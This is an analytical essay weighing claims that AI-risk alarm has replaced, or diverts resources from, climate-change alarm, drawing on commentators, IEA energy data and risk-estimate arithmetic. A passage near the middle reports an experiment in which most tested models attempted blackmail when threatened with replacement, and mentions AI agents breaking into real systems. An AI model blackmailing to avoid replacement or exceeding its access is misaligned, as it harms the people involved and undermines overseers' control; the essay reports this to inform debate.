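The study would have to be large, because the effects in earlier research were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each. Evensen and colleagues found only one decline in Britain, of 0.09 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that size would take about 1,900 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 per group, or 25,000 in all. If Hoes and Gilardi's third study had equal groups of 1,200, it could reliably detect only effects above about 0.11, so it may have missed a distraction effect as small as the decline in Britain.

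Experiments on the public, however well designed, leave out editors, ministers and foundation boards, who have limited pages, meetings and budgets whatever their personal concerns. Researchers can study these groups' decisions by using accidents of timing. In a 2007 study of natural disasters abroad, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games, which kept it out of the news. This happened even though the victims' needs were the same and nobody had decided to care less about them. A similar study could examine whether climate disasters and decisions get less coverage and less money when they fall in the same week as a major AI story.

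## The claim that AI alarm has replaced climate alarm

Since late 2025, conservative commentators in the United States and Britain have argued that fear of AI is replacing fear of climate change for reasons that have little to do with AI itself. They say the same people, or the same political programme, needed a new catastrophe. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) makes the milder observation that AI has quickly become a leading topic of global conversation, which could be due to the chance timing of news events.

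### Who makes the claim

The claim's most influential supporter is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former "AI czar". In June 2026 he told the television host Larry Kudlow that "AI has become the new climate change". According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he objected to claims of an "imminent catastrophe" requiring government intervention, saying there was "very little evidence to support it". He also said he was open to evidence and that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon". His main fear was that the United States would overreact and lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months.

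Sacks had been making the underlying accusation for a year. In *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, a May 2025 episode of the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts, he called worries about superintelligence and job losses legitimate but said that advocates were exaggerating them to bring about "global AI governance". He traced their money to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and noted that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped set it up, was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. That November he called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed its "propaganda money" for the fact that 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. These opinions matter more than most podcasters' because the podcast has influenced the president's AI policy,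 as Basu (2026) describes in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

The British columnist Toby Young made the fullest case for this claim in The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026). He was reviewing *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about the former Google executive Mo Gawdat that its promoters compared to Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Young thought it no coincidence that new prophets had appeared "just as the bottom has fallen out of the market for climate alarmism". He wrote that Greta Thunberg had moved on to Palestine, and that figures such as Gawdat and Geoffrey Hinton had "popped up to fill the gap". He argued that educated liberals welcomed these new prophets because the remedy is always more regulators, committees and think tanks, which means more jobs for them.

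*The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, from the American newsletter The Dossier, names several people and institutions that have warned about both climate change and AI. It calls fear of AI "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line".

The broadcaster Glenn Beck argued differently in The Blaze's *Bill Gates quietly retires climate terror as AI takes the throne*, writing that when elites drop a crisis, "it's because a better one has replaced it". He expects governments and companies to use AI for surveillance and control, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Beck thinks the public should be more frightened of AI, while Young and The Dossier think it is already too frightened. Beck also attributes the redundancies at Amazon to AI, while The Dossier attributes them to a campaign against bureaucracy.

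### Bill Gates's climate memo

Beck's evidence was a memo that Bill Gates published on 28 October 2025, shortly before the COP30 climate conference in Brazil. Gates had written *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster* (2021) and invested heavily in clean technology, so a change of mind from him was newsworthy.

Bravender (2025), in *Scientists fume over Bill Gates climate memo*, quotes the memo's two central statements, that climate change "will have serious consequences" but "will not lead to humanity's demise". Gates argued that a "doomsday" outlook had led people to focus too much on near-term emissions targets and was drawing resources away from better ways to improve life in a warming world. According to Worland (2025), in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates' Climate Memo*, Gates instead wanted more money for global health, more emphasis on adapting to a warmer climate, and investment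 in technologies such as advanced nuclear power and cleaner manufacturing. He still wrote that preventing each tenth of a degree of warming would do a great deal of good.

President Trump said that Gates had admitted he was completely wrong and that the "hoax" was over. Gates called this a misreading. Many climate scientists disliked the memo, mainly because of the message it would send to the governments meeting in Brazil. But few of them expected warming to wipe out humanity, so on that point Gates was closer to the scientific mainstream than to Trump.

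The memo seems to support the replacement claim because Gates urged calm about the climate in it and then raised the alarm about AI ten months later. In August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on the "turbulent AI era". GeekWire lists the dangers it covers, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, engineered diseases and machines that kill without a human decision. According to Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*, he wanted an international organisation to manage risks that cross borders.

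Gates's longer record makes this look less like a switch. In January 2015 he wrote on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and did not understand why some people were not. He launched his main clean-energy initiative that same year and published his climate book six years later. He signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023. He did become more worried in 2026, and Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) presents the essay as a striking change from one of technology's leading optimists. But he had been concerned about both dangers for a decade, and in 2025 he promoted health, rather than AI, at the climate's expense. His annual letter of January 2026 still discussed climate change (Shein, *Bill Gates*, 2026).

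### Did one alarm rise as the other fell?

Put together, the commentators' arguments have five steps:

1. Alarm about climate change has fallen.
2. Alarm about AI rose as it fell.
3. The same people raise both alarms.
4. Both alarms serve the same political ends.
5. Alarm about AI therefore does not rest on evidence.

The first step is true of attention, as the decline in newspaper coverage shows, but much less true of concern, since the public still ranked climate change first in AXA's 2026 survey. Thunberg is also an odd example for Young to choose, because by his account she left climate activism for a cause unrelated to AI.

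Whether the second step holds depends on which rise in alarm is meant. AI first became an international issue in 2023, when climate change was still a much larger worry. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reports that 64% of people in 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge that year, while 26% said the same of AI. AI was therefore not filling a gap left by climate change. The larger rise in alarm in 2026 fits the claim better, because climate coverage had been shrinking for years by then. But it followed a series of break-ins by AI agents and a widely read resignation, which would probably have frightened people even if climate coverage had not shrunk.

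Rising alarm about AI and falling alarm about climate change are weak evidence that one replaced the other, because many other subjects also faded between 2021 and 2026. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) presents the pandemic as the predecessor, and inflation or the war in Ukraine could be chosen instead. If the replacement theory works equally well with any earlier crisis, it does not show that climate change had a special role.

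### Are they the same people?

The people who developed the case for AI risk mostly had no prominent role in climate campaigning.

| Person | Field | Early warnings about AI | Connection with climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI theory | 2001, in a long paper on "friendly" AI | No prominent role |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | 2002, in *Existential Risks* | Considered it a lesser existential risk |
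| Stuart Russell | AI | 1995, when his textbook asked what would happen if AI succeeded; public warnings from 2014 | No prominent role |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | 2023, on leaving Google | No prominent role |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks | 2023, after ChatGPT | Co-wrote a 2019 survey of ways machine learning could help cut emissions |

Yudkowsky had started an institute in 2000 to build superintelligence as fast as possible, then concluded that it would be dangerous. He and Bostrom were writing about the danger several years before *An Inconvenient Truth* made climate change a mass cause in 2006. Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in 1993. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren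 traces the movement to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the forum LessWrong, although she finds the resemblance between the two causes "uncanny".

Bengio is a partial exception, because he worked on both subjects. But his climate work was about how AI could help, and he turned to AI's dangers after seeing how quickly his own field had advanced. Hinton, whom Young accuses of filling the gap, told Reuters in May 2023 that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He added that he would not want to devalue climate change, which he also considered a huge risk.

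Sacks's own account of the movement's origins also counts against this step. He blames effective altruism, which seeks to do the most good with limited resources, and technology donors such as Dustin Moskovitz. Effective altruists have often annoyed climate campaigners by ranking AI above climate change, partly because so many people already work on the climate. If they are behind the alarm about AI, the alarm did not come from the climate movement.

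The Dossier has better examples of concern about both climate change and AI. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement and said that the failure to heed early climate warnings was a reason to think AI through. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned about both ecological collapse and AI. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, cited climate change and AI when it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026.

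In each case, though, concern about AI was added to other concerns. McKibben warned about robotics and genetic engineering in his 2003 book *Enough*, before he founded the climate group 350.org. Harari wrote at length about AI in *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. The *Bulletin* began in 1945 with a focus on nuclear weapons, and it kept that concern when it started considering climate change in its clock decision in 2007. These examples show that some people who work on catastrophic risks worry about several of them.

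A defender of the claim could reply that where the idea of AI risk came from matters less than why people listened to it. Bostrom may have been sincere in 2002, but perhaps millions of people started listening because they had tired of climate change and wanted another apocalypse. Young suggests something like this when he says the educated elite has "an inexhaustible appetite for secular millenarianism". Nothing in the table rules out this version of the claim.

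The claim does not easily explain why many people on the left take climate change seriously but reject warnings about AI. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman accuses liberals, himself included, of treating AI as the right once treated the climate: "The deniers are us." *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) mocks Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's existential threat. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes standing apart at a community gathering, thinking of the floods in Nepal, while others huddled around a phone showing a meme about a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. In polling on the 2023 statement, people who rejected it often said that climate change mattered more.

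These few individual voices cannot show what most climate supporters think. Researchers could find out by tracking climate campaigners' posts over several years, as the Bluesky study did with people who followed the war in Ukraine. If the audience version is right, many of those who stopped posting about the climate should have started posting about extinction from AI.

### Do both alarms serve the same politics?

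Some politicians treat the two dangers alike. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres, were also leading supporters of the Green New Deal, a plan for huge public investment in clean energy. Krugman (2026), in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, calls AI and climate "the same story of mass destruction" and blames the Trump administration for both. A voter who heard only these people could reasonably conclude that the argument about AI was the climate argument applied to a new subject.

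The wider coalition also includes people on the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the same call to prohibit superintelligence as Beck, and Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Senator Ted Cruz too. Even public ownership of AI companies appeals to some people on both sides. Sanders proposed that the government take half of the big AI companies, and Ma (2026) reports that Sacks opposed the bill but acknowledged that the idea appealed to conservatives too. The same week, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Nolan (2026). In recent years, few Americans this far to the right have supported climate policy.

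The two industries have also responded differently to the alarm, although Young writes that Big Tech has taken Big Oil's place as the enemy. Oil companies spent decades casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of the main AI companies signed the warning about extinction. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", with regulation for companies that would not cooperate. Krugman writes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman then backed him.

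Both causes do tend to produce calls for regulation and international bodies. People propose the same remedies for almost any danger that crosses borders and that companies have little reason to prevent, including nuclear proliferation and the hole in the ozone layer. The Dossier regards the shared remedies as proof that the danger is interchangeable and that central control is the real aim. But someone who sincerely feared AI would ask for much the same things as someone who merely wanted power, so we cannot infer the motive from the requests.

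### The best reasons for suspicion

A more careful sceptic could argue that the public has heard confident predictions of disaster before, that the people making the new ones have something to gain, and that politicians are following a familiar pattern. All three points have some truth, and none depends on the same people having started both alarms.

Young's example of a failed prediction is Al Gore's forecast that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2014. Gore did say in 2009 that there was a 75% chance of this within five to seven years, citing a scientist who then disowned the figure. About 5 million square kilometres of ice remained in September 2014, compared with around 7 million when satellite records began in 1979. The IPCC was much more cautious in its official 2013 assessment, saying that a nearly ice-free September was likely before the middle of the century if emissions stayed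 high. Gore had publicised an extreme estimate, and when it proved wrong, trust also fell in people who had never made that estimate.

There are also examples from AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, fearing people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) describes an August 2025 post in which Sacks argued that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five American companies were competing closely and none had taken a clear lead, though he added that this could change. His other example is weaker. On the podcast he said that early warnings about AI and bioweapons had been discredited, but that same month Anthropic had tightened the safeguards on its newest model because it could no longer rule out that the model would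 help someone make such a weapon.

The Dossier's most specific evidence concerns jobs. It cites Yale researchers who found that AI had not caused major disruption across the American labour market, and Anthropic's own research from March 2026, which found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. These findings are a fair answer to anyone who says that AI has already put millions out of work, but a poor one to the forecast in the Senate report behind Sanders's warning, that AI could destroy nearly 100 million jobs *in a decade*. They have no bearing on extinction, because humans could lose control of AI while employment was still full.

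The Dossier also argues that no outcome could prove the alarmists wrong, since they can call any quiet year a delay or a success. That is true of some warnings, and the best protection is to ask for predictions that events can contradict. Failed predictions of extinction are also hard to count fairly, because nobody would survive to record a correct one, and the record would contain only failures even if the risk were high. This bias does not affect the record of predictions about smaller disasters.

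The second reason for suspicion is incentives, since regulation creates work for experts and a warning can make a company's product sound powerful. On the May 2025 podcast, Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. But Anthropic has raised money so often since 2023 that almost any warning would fall near a funding round, and the one that prompted the episode came nearly three months after a round had closed. In 2024 the company also persuaded California legislators to weaken a safety bill and then stopped short of formally endorsing it, which would be strange if it were using fear to bring about regulation.

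Critics on the left draw the opposite conclusion from the same incentives. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction has helped AI companies avoid binding rules by shifting politicians' attention from proven harms to speculative ones. Officials are thus accused of using the warnings to control the industry, while the industry is accused of using them to escape regulation. Each theory may be true of some people, but neither can explain the whole movement.

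The accusers have interests too. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists an AI coding start-up and a defence contractor among the firm's investments. Young himself relies on a commercial incentive when he writes that companies will keep AI safe without new rules because an escaped chatbot would destroy their businesses. OpenAI's business survived when its agents broke into Hugging Face two months later.

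The third point, about familiar scripts, is the strongest, because advocates of AI safety use the climate script openly. Google DeepMind's head asked governments to treat AI as seriously as climate change, and the UN modelled its scientific panel on the IPCC. Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, writes that the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians ignore an approaching comet, was originally about climate change and is now for "AI doomers like me". Bregman took his title from Gore. Campaigners also borrow from other causes. Some want an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves American medicines, and others want a version of the nuclear inspectorate. Campaigners ordinarily reuse scripts that have worked before, as those who banned cluster munitions did when they learned from the landmine campaign.

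### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if the first four steps were true, the fifth would not follow. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that some wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

A little arithmetic shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose that you give a danger a 10% chance of being real before you hear any warning. An impartial expert would sound the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. After hearing this expert's warning, you should raise your estimate to 25%:

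0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Now suppose the expert profits from alarm and would warn of danger 90% of the time whether or not it was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so your estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero. A motive can make testimony worthless, but it doesn't make the danger less likely, and you have to judge that from the other evidence.

For AI, some of that evidence comes from the behaviour of the systems. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Nobody could test this on the machines of the time. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated office.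 Most of the models tried blackmail when the researchers threatened them with replacement and let them read emails containing personal information about the executive responsible.

The experiment does not prove Chatonsky's claim that this was the "rational thing" for the models to do. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves. The models had also learned from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and may have been imitating those stories. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence in one respect, because the agents attacked real systems without a script pushing them to do so. They are still far from showing that AI could overpower humanity.

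Critics of the AI industry can therefore accept the incidents and reject the conclusion. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face attack but still calls claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious. It treats the reckless expansion of computing in the race for human-level AI as a bigger threat. This objection addresses the argument itself, so it is more useful than a theory about why people believe the argument.

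Sacks has also changed his position since June, when he said he was open to evidence. In September, after the break-ins, he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October Gates warned that AI could kill a billion people. Terzo (2026), in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates*, reports that Sacks responded by questioning whether any regulation could work. That is a serious question, but a danger can be real even if nobody has yet found a good law against it.

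In 2024, Sacks himself seemed to think the danger was real. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most mental work, was "a potential successor species".

### The opposite complaint

Other writers think that governments have not been alarmed enough by AI, and that climate change shows what they could have done. One example is *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest article from 4 December on Watts Up With That?, a website well known for its hostility to climate policy. It argues that national interests largely determine how far governments depart from scientific assessments: "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". The article shares Young's view of climate alarm but is hard to reconcile with his view of AI, because governments that dismiss AI can hardly have adopted it as their new excuse for control.

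The article's explanation, which is based on national interests, is more convincing than its claim that AI alarm has replaced climate alarm. The United States has left the Paris Agreement and is leaving the climate convention, and its government does not lean towards alarm about AI either. The explanation would predict this, because the country has large oil, gas and AI industries to protect.

Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI, accepts climate science but makes a similar complaint. Writing for the Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, he calls climate change and loss of control over AI two "civilisation-scale risks" and says the world is taking only the first seriously. By his account, climate change has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars and, in Australia, compulsory financial disclosures. AI has some underfunded safety institutes, voluntary promises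 from companies and a research community that would fit in one conference hall.

He attributes the difference to what he calls legibility. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores measure the climate, but no instrument can yet verify that a highly capable AI shares its makers' intentions. He regards climate change as the stronger known risk and AI as the more uncertain one with the worse possible outcome, and he wants governments to act on both. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, takes a similar position for different reasons. After writing that AI was a bigger priority than the climate, he explained that he did not want climate change to get less attention. He was concerned that AI was moving faster than laws and institutions could, so that decisions in the next few years might shape how people handle every other problem.

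Chatonsky overstates the contrast in places. He calls for a UN-backed scientific panel on AI with the power to run shared tests, but the UN had created a panel ten months before he wrote, though without that power. He also writes that no safety testing is compulsory before release, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. He is right that climate change is far ahead of AI in money and law.

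It is harder to say whether that makes AI neglected. Cutting emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles and furnaces all over the world, which would cost trillions even if everyone agreed to it. AI safety research mostly needs skilled people and computing time, so equal concern about the two dangers would not lead to equal budgets. It is better to compare how much good the next million dollars would do in each field. In clean energy, it would cover part of the cost of one wind turbine, but it could noticeably enlarge the field of AI safety because so few people work on it.

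## The claim that AI risk diverts effort from climate change

Chatonsky and Hopkins want governments to do more about AI without doing less about the climate. Many critics doubt this is possible. They say AI takes attention, money or energy away from work on climate change, whatever the motives of the people raising the alarm. Some object to talk of extinction, some to any speculative danger that competes with a proven one, and some to the electricity AI uses. These objections need separate answers, because AI could use a great deal of electricity whether or not anyone warns of extinction.

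### Limited money, laws and attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues criticized talk of extinction from AI in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in 2023 soon after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. Three of the four belonged to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google. They argued that governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funding has to follow priorities. They expected that making extinction from AI a global priority would draw attention away from problems they considered more urgent, including climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

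Climate change plays a small part in the essay, which is mostly about present harms from AI, such as surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. Richards and colleagues did not want to stop research on extinction from AI, but they objected to ranking that risk with climate change because they thought it very unlikely and expected plenty of warning. They argued that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a machine that wiped out humanity would soon fail too. Only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and each step towards one would give people a chance to intervene.

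Some people who claim that AI risk diverts effort from climate change have compared AI with asteroids. A large enough asteroid could wipe out humanity, they argue, but an impact is so improbable that society spends little on preventing one and concentrates on problems such as clean energy. The comparison works only if a catastrophe from AI is also very improbable, which is disputed. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet and about 1 in 10 from AI. NASA has also spent more than $100 million a year on planetary defence in recent years, about as much as philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Governments can evidently fund protection against an unlikely catastrophe without giving up on clean energy.

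The essay gives no evidence that warnings about AI had reduced work on climate change. Later research has found limits on attention more often than limits on concern.

The objection to speculative dangers could still apply even if warnings about AI took no effort away from climate change, because a hypothetical danger might not deserve the same standing as a documented one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial contrasted AI's future harms with its present ones, but the same reasoning would put climate change ahead of extinction from AI.

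### How much energy AI uses

The physicist Hansson makes the complaint about energy in *Is our embrace of AI naïve*. He wants the resources "wasted on AI" to go to vital needs, and argues that solving the climate crisis does not require AI because people have known the solutions for decades. Hansson also fears superintelligence, comparing its developers to a zebra that builds an artificial lion. He therefore argues against AI itself, not against the people who warn about it.

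People who warn about AI risk would reduce AI's emissions if they managed to slow the industry down. The complaint about AI's energy use supports the diversion claim only if their warnings make the AI boom bigger, for example by convincing investors that the technology is powerful or governments that they are in a race.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes widely used estimates of the energy involved. The table combines figures from two IEA publications, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, and *AI and climate change*, from a year earlier. The first percentage uses the figure for world electricity use in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

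| Data centres | Recent figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) |
| Share of the world's electricity | 1.7% (2025) | About 3% (2030) |
| Carbon dioxide from that electricity | 180 million tonnes (2024) | 350 million tonnes (2035) |
| Share of carbon dioxide from burning fuel | 0.5% (2024) | 1% (2030) |

These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email and video streaming. The forecast for 2035 is a little more than the carbon dioxide the United Kingdom now emits in a year.

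Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused centres used 50% more. The increase across all data centres was about 70 TWh, roughly one-twelfth of the growth in the world's electricity use that year. Other causes of the growth include factories, air conditioning and electric vehicles.

The forecasts are uncertain because the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from. American developers who do not want to wait for a grid connection are building their own gas plants, and the IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of these by 2030. Gas plants can run for decades, so some of the emissions could continue after the AI boom ends.

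AI could also cut emissions. Existing programs can find methane leaks, adjust heating and cooling, and choose better routes for vehicles. The IEA estimated that widespread use of such programs could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what it expected data centres to emit. But the agency found "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption. It also warned that the savings could be marginal, for example if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport.

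Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) puts the potential savings from AI at about 5% of energy-related emissions, and quotes the IEA's caution that this is "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". The savings are also a poor justification for ever larger AI models, because a gas company, for example, can look for leaks with a small specialised program.

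AI could raise energy demand more through its effect on the economy than through its own electricity use. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while data centres would use about 1% of the world's final energy. Known uses of AI could save about 3%. These effects could largely cancel out, and the agency expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth.

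Evans (2026), in a Carbon Brief article on the International Energy Agency's latest annual outlook, reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, despite the growth of data centres. The world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. AI is making climate change somewhat worse, but almost all of the problem would remain if every data centre closed.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

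The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote his paper partly as a reply to *Nature*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real risk was about 1 in 100.

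Price argues that if AI threatens the whole species, people should demand much more safety than NASA did. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, much as criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm.

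The obvious objection is that people could use the principle to stop almost any project. A 1 in 100 chance of losing seven astronauts is an expected loss of 0.07 lives. A disaster that would kill eight billion people has the same expected loss at a probability of about 1 in 114 billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and anyone who can imagine a project causing such a disaster could use the principle to oppose it. Richards and colleagues compare the argument for prioritising AI risk with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

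Price accepts that experts have to filter out fantasies, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Someone who accepts even a tenth of that figure is not making Pascal's wager. Price's reply doesn't work against a critic who thinks such figures are baseless, because that critic disputes whether the experts know anything.

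Price's paper is not about climate change, and his principle is no reason to put AI ahead of it. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued in 2009 that a small chance of catastrophic warming should weigh heavily in climate policy. With a low bar for taking a danger seriously, governments should take both seriously, but the bar does not determine which should get additional funding.

### Ord's estimates and the argument from timing

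Ord's 2020 estimates are the most common basis for ranking the two. In an interview with the *80,000 Hours* podcast that year, he explained that his 1 in 10 for AI combined two judgements. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that they would lose control of the future if they did:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

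For climate change, he looked for ways that warming could directly end civilisation for good. He found none convincing but could not rule out the possibility, and settled on an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI is still about 11 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. The comparison is less reliable if climate change also makes other catastrophes more likely, for example by causing wars, as Ord thought it could. He put the total existential risk at 1 in 6. If warming were responsible for just 1% of that total, it would add a risk of 1 in 600, more than his estimate for its direct effects.

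The argument from timing is that AI may cause its worst harm before climate change does. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) note in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to AI risk, that machines with general human-level intelligence might arrive before the most severe effects of warming. Ord thought that, other things being equal, risks that come soon should take priority, since people can deal with later ones later.

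Forecasts of AI have been unstable. In 2022, AI researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. The change favours the argument from timing, but it also shows that any particular date is not very reliable.

The argument is weaker on the climate side. Warming already kills people, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so governments can't put off cutting emissions until the damage is severe. According to Evans, even in the outlook's most ambitious scenario, warming stays above 1.5°C for decades before returning to that level by 2100.

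Uncertainty about AI timelines is a reason to discount only some of the benefits of climate work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that by 2050 AI will have either solved the climate problem or made it irrelevant by destroying civilisation. The benefits that emission cuts bring after 2050 would then be worth half as much, but the lives they save sooner would still count in full.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that AI safety is "in no way an either-or issue", because safe superintelligence might help to solve every other problem. But in the same discussion they suggest that AI risk should dominate other concerns for this reason, which would mean taking money and people from other work. Their hope also assumes that someone will make superintelligence safe, so it offers little reassurance to people who expect that effort to fail.

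### What an extra dollar buys

Neither the size of a danger nor its date determines where the next dollar should go. The good an extra dollar does depends on how much of the danger it removes:

expected deaths prevented = probability × deaths if it happens × share of the danger removed

This example uses Ord's two probabilities, but the other figures are invented. Extinction would kill eight billion people. Ordinary warming would kill 80 million over the century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from climate change adds eight million expected deaths, for a total of 88 million. An extra $10 million would remove one-millionth of the danger from climate change but one ten-thousandth of the danger from AI, because AI safety is a much smaller field.

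| Danger | Expected deaths | Share that $10 million removes | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 88 million | 1 in 1 million | 88 |
| AI, 10% chance of extinction | 800 million | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |
| AI, 0.1% chance | 8 million | 1 in 10,000 | 800 |
| AI, 0.1% chance, harder to reduce | 8 million | 1 in 1 million | 8 |
| AI, 10% chance, almost impossible to reduce | 800 million | 1 in 100 million | 8 |

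If the probability of extinction from AI is 0.1% instead of 10%, $10 million spent on AI safety does a hundredth as much good. Climate change is then the larger danger, with 11 times as many expected deaths as AI. But the money still does nine times as much good when spent on AI safety as it does when spent on climate change.

That conclusion depends on how much AI safety work achieves. If $10 million of AI safety work removes only one-millionth of the danger from AI, climate work does 11 times as much good. In the last row, AI is by far the greater danger, but AI safety work is still a worse use of money because nobody knows how to reduce that danger.

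The share of AI risk that extra funding would remove is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of extinction, but it gets much less discussion. Extra funding could even increase the risk. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research but also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, so some critics think safety researchers have sped up the AI race they fear. Climate funding also varies in its effects. A successful campaign for a clean-energy law might cut far more emissions than the same money spent on solar panels.

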